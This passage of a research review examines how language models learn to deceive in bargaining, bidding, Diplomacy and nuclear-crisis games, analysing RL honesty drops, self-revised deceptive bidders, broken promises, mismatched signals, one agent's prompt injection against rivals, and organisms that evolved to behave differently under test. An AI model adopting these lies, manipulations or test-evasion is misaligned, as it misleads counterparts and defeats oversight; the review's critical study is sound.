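How the training scaled rewards also affected honesty. Ranking the attempts gives a small advantage over the next-best attempt as much weight as a large one. When the researchers rewarded the profit itself instead, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18, about half as much as before, while the GRPO buyer's honesty still fell by 0.30.

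They also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. It became a tougher seller than buyer, so prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and it closed fewer deals. When the CISPO version bargained with its copy and only the buyer knew both limits, the share of available surplus they realised fell from 90% before training to 83%. The share fell most, by 14 percentage points, when the CISPO version sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. When both sides were trained and neither knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and by 0.43 with CISPO.

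This is a bad result even for the model's own profits. When one model plays both sides, it loses as a buyer whatever it gains as a seller, so its average profit is half the surplus from the deals it closes. Tougher bargaining can't raise that average, and every lost deal lowers it. But each attempt earned a reward only for its own side, and pushing harder still raised that reward, given how the other side was behaving at the time.

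### Bidders that revise their own instructions

An agent can also learn from rewards without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each of two bidders received a private description of what it could really offer, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose between them based on their public statements. A second copy of GPT-4o saw the private descriptions and counted deceptive claims. After one session, a bidder reviewed the exchange and rewrote its own instructions.

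These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception and the bidders were free to draw their own lessons.

| Model | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
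| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |

Bidders of equal quality would each win about half the time, so the low starting win rates suggest that the tested bidder usually had less to offer than its rival. If so, many of its later wins gave the client a worse supplier. At the start, the bidders already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. Their written reflections suggest that most of these falsehoods were deliberate. When left to draw its own lessons, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns.

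Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins, but it is hard to tell from their numbers how much of the improvement came from deceiving more. When they told GPT-5 that deception was allowed but did not let it revise its instructions, it deceived in 78% of its turns and won 8% of contracts. After it revised its instructions without that permission, it deceived in the same share of turns but won 48% of contracts. The revision must have improved something besides the amount of deception. It may have led to more convincing lies or to better bids, since the bidder had also seen what its rival offered.

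The researchers also steered some bidders towards honesty. These bidders often won too, and Gemini won every contract. But about 40% of their turns were still deceptive, and Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign that honest bidders need more elaborate rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The steered bidders deceived too often for their results to show how an honest bidder would do.

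The same problem weakens their finding that deception carries over to new tasks better than honesty does. When the researchers moved bidders to nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all nine after guidance towards deception and six after guidance towards honesty. Neither version was reliably honest.

The set-up also favoured lying. The client had no way of checking what a bidder could deliver, and the experiment ended when it chose a winner, so no bidder had to do the work it had promised. In a real contract the client would eventually find out, and might refuse to pay.

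### When honest tactics win

A bargainer's average profit is the chance of a deal multiplied by the profit per deal. In *Deal or No Deal?*, the toughest model closed 57% of its talks with people and earned 8.0 points per deal, for an average of 4.6 points per talk. The imitation model closed 77% and earned 6.2 points per deal, for an average of about 4.7. The tougher model would have needed to close about 60% of its talks to come out ahead. It closed 94% against the compliant partner it practised on. Honest or gentle tactics therefore earn more when the other side is willing to walk away from a bad deal, and an agent learns this only if it trains against such partners.

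A much larger experiment found the same trade-off. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as assertiveness and competitive tactics.

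Warm agents reached more deals than colder agents but earned less per deal. In the lease and job negotiations, they still earned more points overall. Dominant agents earned more per deal but created less value for the two sides together.

A warm agent can still be dishonest, however, as the cheerful betrayers in *Diplomacy* were. Instructions can tell an agent both to be charming and to misstate its limit. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't measure false claims. The instructions they compared also differed in many other ways, so warmth may not have caused all of the difference. Their results show that an agent trained on profit has some reason to become friendlier, but don't show whether it would become more truthful.

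The two most successful agents relied more on information than on false statements. The one that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its position. This was manipulation because it exploited a known weakness, and the other agents rated the experience of dealing with it among the worst 4%. The agent with the best combined results planned carefully before each negotiation and kept its plans from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

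Honesty has another advantage when the parties are dividing more than one thing, because each can give up what it values least. A feint can spoil such a trade if the other party believes it. In the dialogue about the hats, the person could have believed that the model wanted books and offered it all four books and one hat. That offer would have given the model five points instead of ten and left the person with four instead of six. When the parties are bargaining only over price, a false limit doesn't carry this risk, although it can still prevent a deal.

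This suggests that training agents for profit should favour honesty most when the other side can check claims, can refuse a deal without much loss, and has several issues to trade. Penalties for broken agreements could strengthen the effect. The grocery market had almost none of these features. Price was the only issue, there was no way to check claims, and the untrained buyers sometimes agreed to pay more than their limit.

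### Deception without human records

Reward alone can produce misleading behaviour, as Pluribus showed when it learned to bluff through self-play. The mathematics of poker explains why.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent must pay 100 to call, and wins 200 if the bet was a bluff. If a fraction f of such bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

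200 × f = 100 × (1 − f),

which gives f = 1/3. If the player bluffs less than that, the opponent can safely fold to every bet. If the player bluffs more, the opponent profits by always calling. With a bet of $50, the same calculation gives a bluffing rate of 1/4.

Self-play can find these rates because they follow from the payoffs, whereas a copy of human players would keep to the human rate. Researchers could therefore try to distinguish inherited deception from rediscovered deception by changing the payoffs and continuing the training. If the agent's rate of deception moves to the new optimum, the reward is controlling that rate, although the agent may still have first learned the tactic from people.

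Simulated evolution provides a stranger case, in which the organisms had no human examples to copy. It comes from a collection of anecdotes published in 2020 by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and others, which Ying and colleagues cite. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making his digital organisms reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The population evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing there, while continuing to reproduce faster outside it.

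These cases show that deception doesn't require human data, but they are weak evidence of how language models learn it. The poker player bluffed by placing a bet, and the organisms only had to stop copying themselves. An agent that invents a rival rice stall needs to know what a rival offer is and how to describe one convincingly. The language models in these experiments had learned this from human writing. Most of the evidence also comes from models that misled others before they were trained for profit, so reward could reinforce behavior they already had.

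The models in the 2017 experiment learned language only from the 5,808 recorded dialogues, so counting the feints in those dialogues could show whether people had supplied the tactic. But a few human feints wouldn't prove that a model had copied them, since it could have combined ordinary messages into a feint by itself.

If agents learn to deceive mainly from reward, removing lies from the records will protect people only a little. The grocery experiment used 1,024 simulated bargains per training step. An agent that invented a rival offer in one bargain out of twenty would do so about 50 times per step. Even if filtering the records made this a hundred times rarer, the agent would still do it about once every two steps. If the sellers kept believing the invented offers, the reward could start to strengthen the tactic again within a few steps.

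To separate the effects of the records and the reward, researchers could train one model to imitate honest records and another to imitate deceptive ones, then reward both for profit in the same way. If the first model stayed more honest, the records would have had a lasting effect. If both ended up lying equally often, the records would have affected only how quickly the models reached that rate.

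## How general language models behave in games of alliance and crisis

The models in this section are general assistants. They learned from a broad range of human text, including history and writing on strategy, and were then post-trained, but not tuned for these games or rewarded for winning them. If they can make and break alliances anyway, that ability came from their general training. It is harder to tell whether that training also inclined them to use it, because a model needs instructions on what game it is playing and what to try to achieve, and those instructions can themselves invite deception.

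### Off-the-shelf models playing Diplomacy

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets any language model play full games of Diplomacy, including the negotiations (*Democratizing Diplomacy*). Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Players negotiated for three rounds before each set of moves, and a game ended in the in-game year 1925 if nobody had won.

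*Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 preprint, gave models higher scores for surviving longer, holding more supply centres and winning earlier. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Google's small Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, with 29.4.

The researchers say they kept the prompts minimal to avoid biasing the models. But the standard prompt, included in the preprint, gives each player the goal "Achieve world domination by controlling 18 supply centers" and the tip "Expand aggressively". It contains no instructions about honesty or deception.

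To measure promise-keeping, the researchers examined four of the models in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises each model made as France, and a second copy compared them with the model's next orders. The researchers call the share of broken promises the betrayal rate, but in this report's terms these are broken commitments, because nobody checked whether the other player had relied on them. The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

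| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Staying out of a conflict | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or to support another player. Duffy and colleagues think the models are starting to weigh the strategic downsides of promises, keeping those that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit their options. But mistakes in writing orders probably explain much of the pattern. A player can break a promise of support by writing a faulty order, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The order prompt also included a warning that its list of possible orders left out supports for other players' units,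 so a model trying to keep such a promise had to work out the right order itself.

Promises of non-aggression are better evidence, because a model has to act to break them. Kimi-K2 broke them 2.6 times as often as Gemini did, and it broke promises to stay out of a conflict nearly three times as often. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, but that explains little of the gap in their overall rates of broken promises. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but broken each kind as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

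Even these figures depend on how well a model plays. Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time under the original prompts, so it may have kept many non-aggression promises simply by not moving.

The judging adds more doubt. Three GPT-4o judges agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. All three were the same model with different randomness settings, so they could make the same mistakes. No people played under the same judge, either. The rate isn't comparable to the one for human players in the games with Cicero, who broke their word in 1.5% of messages to one another, because that rate is a share of all messages and this one is a share of promises.

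After each round of talks, the software asked the model to summarise what it had agreed to and whether it intended to do it. These summaries could help separate lies from blunders. If a model promised support, wrote in its summary that it would not give it and then attacked, it was lying, or had at least decided to betray its partner before it wrote its orders. A model that meant to give support but wrote a bad order had made a mistake. The published rates compare only the promises with the orders, but someone could still use the summaries to count how many of the broken promises were lies.

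One case in the preprint does look deliberate. Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back its armies or face war. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, fully complied. France invaded anyway, after noting in its private diary that the attack would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion. In another game, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia though it could have defended the city, and o3 went on to destroy it. The researchers interpret the two games as a sign that Kimi-K2 adapts to its opponent's strength. That may be right, but Kimi-K2 also played different countries and held different positions on the board in the two games.

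Breaking more promises did not obviously help. Kimi-K2 scored 40.6 and Gemini 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Other players liked o3 much better than Kimi-K2, but the two scored about the same in games with messages. In games without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points higher. The researchers suspect that good relations held o3 back, perhaps because it avoided taking territory from friendly players. Alternatively, Kimi-K2 may have benefited from its threats.

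In June 2025, the online publication Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a series of public games among 18 models. Every reported that o3 schemed against and manipulated the other models, that Claude often stubbornly chose peace over victory, and that the most successful models lied and betrayed. These are an observer's descriptions, not measured rates, and the paper didn't track the promises of either o3 or Claude. One measurement does support the description of Claude. Claude Opus 4 was the only model that didn't increasingly rate the other players as enemies as it gained supply centres.

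### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested models in a setting where signals and actions are easier to compare. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

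On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each had a number between −95 and 1000 that the models never saw, and Payne counted a signal as honest if it came within 50 points of the action.

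By this measure, GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's rate varied widely with the stakes.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 (up to deploying nuclear weapons) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 (up to a first tactical strike) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
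| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built up trust while little was at stake and exploited it once the crisis turned nuclear. Claude's explanations sometimes fit this conclusion closely. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for the college's website, Payne (2026) quotes Claude as writing that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

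Some of the pattern comes from the measure, though. Options at the bottom of the scale are close together, so a model that announced a diplomatic protest (3) and then sent troops over the border (50) would count as honest. From 175 upward, nearly every step is at least 75 points, so going one step beyond the signal counts as a mismatch.

Sorting the turns by the action, as Payne appears to have done, has a similar effect. If a model always signalled 350 and then chose 175 or 725 by coin toss, all its low actions would be milder than announced and all its high ones more aggressive, even though it had no plan to build trust. But Gemini exceeded its signals at every level under the same scoring, so Claude's reliability at low stakes can't be entirely an artefact.

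Calling the signals deceptive has a more basic problem. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, alongside the action. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it described, and could only affect the opponent's later opinion of the sender. Claude did write statements that contradicted the action it was choosing, which is evidence of a readiness to deceive. But if its opponents were surprised, it was mainly because they had seen its earlier restraint and expected it to continue.

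GPT-5.2 departed from its signals almost as often as Claude did, although it comes across in the paper as the honest player. Unlike Claude, it mostly threatened more than it carried out. An empty threat is also a broken commitment, even if most people would prefer it to an unannounced nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats to Claude's 34, and its opponents learned to ignore them.

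### Deadlines and the wording of the scenarios

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. Excluding games in which a model played itself, the results almost reversed between the two sets.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
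| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On turn 15, the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it wrote that it was behind, that "there is no future turn to recover", and that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. It then ordered a limited strike and won the game.

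In another of these games, Payne writes, GPT-5.2 used its reputation as a weapon. It had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it threatened a nuclear strike (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). Gemini expected more of the same. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action. Its earlier bluffing had lulled Gemini, but the turn 19 signal was true, and nothing shows that GPT-5.2 had bluffed earlier in order to make Gemini disbelieve it.

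The paper lists that last action as 1000, all-out nuclear war, because the simulation sometimes raised nuclear actions by one to three steps to represent accidents. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and criticizes Payne's totals for mixing them with the models' choices. Two of the three all-out wars were accidents, and only Gemini chose one. If the signal figures also include accidents, they overstate how often models went further than they had announced.

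It is also unclear how much of the change the deadlines caused. Payne acknowledges that he tied each deadline to a particular scenario. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifting power, while those with deadlines included a threatened first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. He says that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario before he enforced the deadline, which would be a much cleaner comparison, but his list of the nine open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

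The scenarios' wording has drawn the most criticism. In *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, a podcast by a history professor, Campo reads out the first-strike prompt, in which failing to act first "means certain destruction", and calls it baiting the AI. The regime-survival prompt includes the nuclear taboo but also the statement that "all options must be considered". Even the mildest scenario includes a warning that backing down will lose the leader allies.

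The scoring also rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Payne finds it alarming that no model picked any of the eight available concessions in about 650 choices, but under these rules a concession lost ground and brought nothing in return. Real bargaining usually has a surplus to divide, and in 1962 each superpower gained something by withdrawing its missiles. The same caution applies to the finding that models went nuclear in 95% of games, which produced what Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call alarming headlines.

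### Copying, reasoning or playing a part

At least three explanations could account for this conduct, and they lead to different expectations about what the models would do elsewhere.

The models may be copying strategic literature, which they certainly know. Claude wrote of managing the "escalation ladder", an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, and Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, much as Thomas Schelling wrote about the uses of seeming irrational. Payne thinks these abilities probably come from human writing. But his prompts contained the phrases "escalation control" and "action rung", so the models could have taken some of the vocabulary from there.

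The models' behavior seems closer to what strategists have written about nuclear war than to what leaders have done in crises. If the models were copying leaders, they should have made occasional concessions and been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. As Campo points out, American war games in the 1980s commonly had NATO use a tactical nuclear weapon to stop a Soviet advance. Strategists have written at length about wars that never happened, and a model's training text contains far more about imagined nuclear exchanges than about leaders deciding to let a dispute drop.

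The copying explanation is weaker for *Diplomacy*. Experienced players seldom leave their units idle, but most of Mistral-Small's orders did, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included little about how to play the game. A model that hasn't learned basic tactics from human players probably didn't learn its rate of broken promises from them either, though it may well have learned how betrayals go from other stories.

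The second explanation is that the models work out what will win. GPT-5.2's behaviour on the last turn fits this, since restraint is useful only if the game continues. The largest gap that Payne quotes between a signal and an action fits too. Claude announced that it would deploy nuclear weapons (175) but instead threatened to destroy cities (850) on turn 40, the last possible turn of a game that supposedly had no deadline. Deception also sometimes worked in *Diplomacy*. When Duffy and colleagues told models playing an isolated Turkey to win over its enemies by a given method, lies changed a hostile player's attitude in 11% of attempts, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness hardly ever worked. The methods were tested only against Mistral-Small, which may be unusually easy to deceive.

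But models that simply worked out how to win should have played better than these did. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model while writing, accurately, that its opponents were taking its restraint for weakness. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) reports the reverse in informal trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini: models aware of the risks of escalation could still be drawn into a spiral. In both cases, the models' choices didn't match their analysis. Payne's prompts also required the models to justify themselves on every turn, so their written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what caused a choice.

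That leaves the possibility that the models were playing the part the prompt gave them, and there is more evidence for this than Payne allows. His profile of one leader, Premier Beta, lists "unpredictable" and "cunning" as traits and describes the leader's style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeats these words when it remarks on its reputation for unpredictability, and once refers to its own "intuitive with bravado" style. According to Payne's own footnote, one of the remarks he attributes to Gemini came from Claude playing Beta against itself. Elsewhere, Claude cites its "role as aggressor" and quotes the scenario to explain why it must attack.

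Prompts had large effects in *Diplomacy* as well. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts in three steps to make the models bolder, ending with the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of idle orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine. Nobody measured whether the bolder models also broke more promises, though this would have taken little extra work with the judges already in place.

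How a decision is framed can even determine whether a model takes part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares nine models' choices in one crisis across languages. It reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine play when asked to make the same decision as a move in an academic game.

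Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. For example, GPT-5.2 never treated unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so on 29% of turns and Claude on 14%. This is a good argument that the role doesn't determine everything, but a weaker one that the role doesn't matter, since all three models received the same dire scenarios and the same scoring, and all three escalated.

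The explanations are probably all true together. The model would have learned its tactics from human writing, the prompt would have made ruthlessness part of the job, and some reasoning about the end of the game would have determined when to act. The prompt's influence matters most to a company that deploys a bargaining agent, because the company writes the prompt. If the ruthlessness came mainly from being told to dominate the world, an agent told to reach a fair deal might show little of it.

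Experiments could show whether models escalate because they reason that it wins, because they copy the literature, or because they are playing a tough leader. If researchers changed the rules so that mutual concessions won the game, models that reason would start to concede, while the others would keep escalating. Replacing Premier Beta with a mild-mannered official who commands the same armies would test the effect of the role. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) partly does this by comparing similar scenarios that differ in sentences about a threat to national survival and the type of weapon available. However, it covers escalation, and a similar test for broken promises would have to let the models make promises first.

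### What the differences between models reveal

The companies' models all learned from broadly similar human text, so if one is passive, one hawkish and one erratic under identical instructions, post-training is a natural place to look for the cause. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. Raters presumably prefer diplomatic language to nuclear threats, and a model might learn to avoid escalation even where it would win. GPT-5.2's conduct under deadlines would then mean that this training sets a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. Even at its most extreme, GPT-5.2 chose military targets, tried to spare population centres and stopped short of all-out war.

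The inference is plausible but has several gaps. "Broadly similar" training text can still differ, and companies don't publish exactly what they train on or filter out. The models also differ in size and architecture, as Payne acknowledges. Gemini 3 Flash is a small, fast model, so comparing it with GPT-5.2 doesn't separate differences between companies from differences between kinds of model. Each model also played only 14 games, spread over seven scenarios, which is not many for judging its character.

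Some evidence suggests that the differences between the companies' models are stable. In an earlier study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had older models from the same three companies play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's cooperated even when this lowered their scores, and Claude was flexible. These results resemble those of the nuclear games closely enough to suggest that something specific to each company, whether post-training or the choice of training text, carries over from one generation of models to the next.

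The results from *Diplomacy* don't fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 was the schemer in that game, Google's Gemini was the most faithful of the four models that Duffy and colleagues tracked, and Every found Claude inclined to peace. Every's remark is about Claude models in general, but its players included Claude Sonnet 4, the model that became a "calculating hawk" in Payne's simulations. So if post-training gives a model a character, that character doesn't reliably predict how the model will treat an ally in a different game.

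Differences between models also don't explain what the models have in common. Even if post-training explains all of the gap between Kimi-K2, which broke half its promises, and Gemini, which broke a third, the third that Gemini broke could still come from human text, the prompt or clumsy orders. The same is true of all three models' refusal to concede anything in a nuclear crisis. Whether models inherit such behavior from human text is mostly a question about what they share, so comparing finished products from different companies can't settle it.

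Two kinds of experiment could help separate the effects of training text from those of post-training. One changes the training text and keeps everything else the same, as Tice and colleagues did with their small models. The other has an open model play the same games before and after post-training. A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use as a player because it continues text instead of following instructions, but it can continue the transcript of a game. If it broke non-aggression pacts as often as the finished assistant did, post-training would have neither caused nor reduced the behavior.

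The newest models in the two main studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025, so the results don't cover any model released in 2026. If post-training matters as much as Payne believes, the results are a poor guide to newer models, because companies revise post-training with every release.

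## What unequal power, information and skill change

Suppose a landlord's bargaining agent is negotiating with a tenant. She has less power than the agent because she has to move by Friday, less information because she knows only what the agent tells her about other applicants, and less skill because she has haggled over rent only once. These disadvantages often occur together, but they affect a bargain in different ways.

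A party with more power can take more without saying anything false. In the rice market, the seller could get $1.00 elsewhere and the buyer would pay up to $2.00, so the even split was $1.50. If the rice will spoil tonight and the seller has no other customer, his outside option is worth nothing, so the even split falls to $1.00 and the buyer saves 50 cents.

A party with better information can mislead the other side, which can't check what it hears. In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed agents constantly misled their counterparts but still won less than half of the surplus. Greater skill makes a liar harder to catch, though it also helps an honest bargainer.

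### When a lie pays

Let g be what a lie gains if it works, L what the liar loses if the other side catches it, and p the chance of that happening. On average, the lie pays when

(1 − p) · g > p · L,

or equivalently when p is below g/(g + L). With g = 10 and L = 40, it pays only if p is below 0.2. At p = 0.1, the liar can expect to gain 9 and lose 4. At p = 0.3, the figures are 7 and 12. The buyer's invented rival offer is the same calculation with a gain of 0.30 and a loss of 0.50, which gives the 37.5% limit worked out earlier.

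Gaps in information and skill make a lie less likely to be caught. If a buyer invents a better offer from the next stall, a seller who can phone that stall will almost always catch the lie, while a first-time seller without a phone may hardly ever catch it.

Power mostly affects L. A seller who could get $1.00 elsewhere gives up 50 cents if he walks away from an honest price of $1.50. A seller whose rice is spoiling gives up a dollar if he walks away from an honest price of $1.00. If the buyer lies to him, he may see through it, complain, and still sell to her at the honest price. She then loses nothing by lying, so she may as well try it even if he will probably notice. Weak parties can therefore be easy targets for deception even when they aren't gullible, because they would lose too much by refusing to deal with a liar.

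But power can also make lying pointless. If the seller must accept the buyer's price or lose everything, the buyer can offer a few cents, and inventing a rival offer would save her almost nothing more. The temptation to lie should be greatest for a party that nobody can punish but that still has something to gain by persuasion.

The condition leaves out scruples. Suppose a liar loses k even if nobody finds out, because a person feels guilty or because developers trained an agent to avoid lying. Lying is then worthwhile only when (1 − p) · g > p · L + k. With k = 5 in the numerical example, the limit on p drops from 0.2 to 0.1. When p is zero, as with a tenant who will never learn whether the other applicants existed, the penalty L has no effect and only k, the agent's equivalent of scruples, can prevent the lie.

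### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

A party may also make a promise honestly and break it later, when it has become strong enough to do so safely. The political scientist James Fearon used this possibility to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and human-level AI systems. In the model, war gives each side a chance of winning everything but harms both, while a bargain gives each a guaranteed share without that harm, so some bargain is always better for both. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one can't trust the other to keep to the terms.

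In a case of the second kind, two sides divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the rising side wins with probability 0.3, and the winner holds the pot in both periods. If they wait until the second period to fight, the rising side wins with probability 0.95. Conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period.

The declining side can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period if it fights now, or 1.2 over the two periods. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pot of 1 in the first period and 0.15 in the second, because the rising side could then get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting and will not accept less. That total of 1.15 is less than 1.2, so the declining side attacks.

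Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 0.65 and the rising side 0.35 in each period to fighting now. Their totals would be 1.3 and 0.7 under the deal, compared with 1.2 and 0.4 from fighting. But once the rising side is strong, it can get 0.85 by breaking the deal, and both sides know this beforehand. Even if the rising side sincerely promises to accept 0.35, the declining side would be unwise to rely on that promise.

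The size of the shift in power causes the trouble in this example, even though nobody lies. If the rising side's later chance of winning were 0.90 instead of 0.95, peace could give the declining side 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, as much as fighting. This is why Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. The example also fits Leeds's finding that a change in a state's power after signing was among the strong predictors of a broken alliance.

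Shops can have the same problem. Suppose a large shop offers to supply a small one at a lower price than the farm it buys from now. The small shop accepts, and the farm finds other customers. The large shop can then raise the price, because the small one has no other supplier. A small shop that foresees this will turn down an offer that could have helped both, while one that doesn't will end up dependent on a competitor. Some language models have tried to create this kind of dependence.

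### Models that ignored their leverage

An agent can exploit a party's weak position only if it notices that weakness, and some models don't. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. People given the same task in an earlier experiment typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. The models' typical prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

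The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make one or both sides strong or weak. For example, a strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and was in no hurry, while a weak buyer had young children, an impatient wife and no other house in mind. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby.

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
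|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers did noticeably better when strong than when weak. GPT-4.1-nano settled at the highest possible price in all four cases, and GPT-4o-mini at the lowest. With o4-mini, strong sellers got almost $9,000 less than weak ones.

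Shah and colleagues also measured how each side gave ground, by fitting its offers to an S-shaped curve,

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y the offer. The offers run between d − b and d + b, a sets how quickly they move, and c sets when. The fastest part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. In a negotiation of T turns, the researchers define rigidity as 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), the share of the time outside that burst. If a side makes most of its concessions in two turns out of five, its rigidity is 0.6.

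By these measures, the models often conceded faster from a strong position than from a weak one, the reverse of good bargaining. Only GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid when strong (0.71) than when weak (0.54), and when the researchers left out the details of the house, it too was less rigid when strong (0.24) than when weak (0.74). These figures are less reliable than the prices because the main negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit so few offers in many ways.

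The prompts may explain part of the result. The strong and the weak buyer both had a "target price" of $225,000, and most buyers opened there. The weak seller's prompt gave a preferred price of $240,000, while the strong seller's highlighted a minimum of $225,000. Each side's limit was the same in every scenario, so a model that judged its outside option only by its limit had little reason to behave differently. A harder test would state each side's outside option in dollars.

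An agent that ignores leverage can still leave weak parties with bad deals. GPT-4.1-nano's buyers paid the most they could afford whether their position was weak or strong. The models also bluffed in the original task, where o4-mini invented an alternative deal 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. Shah and colleagues found that the models invented deals more often when they had less information about the house.

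### Vending machines and dependent rivals

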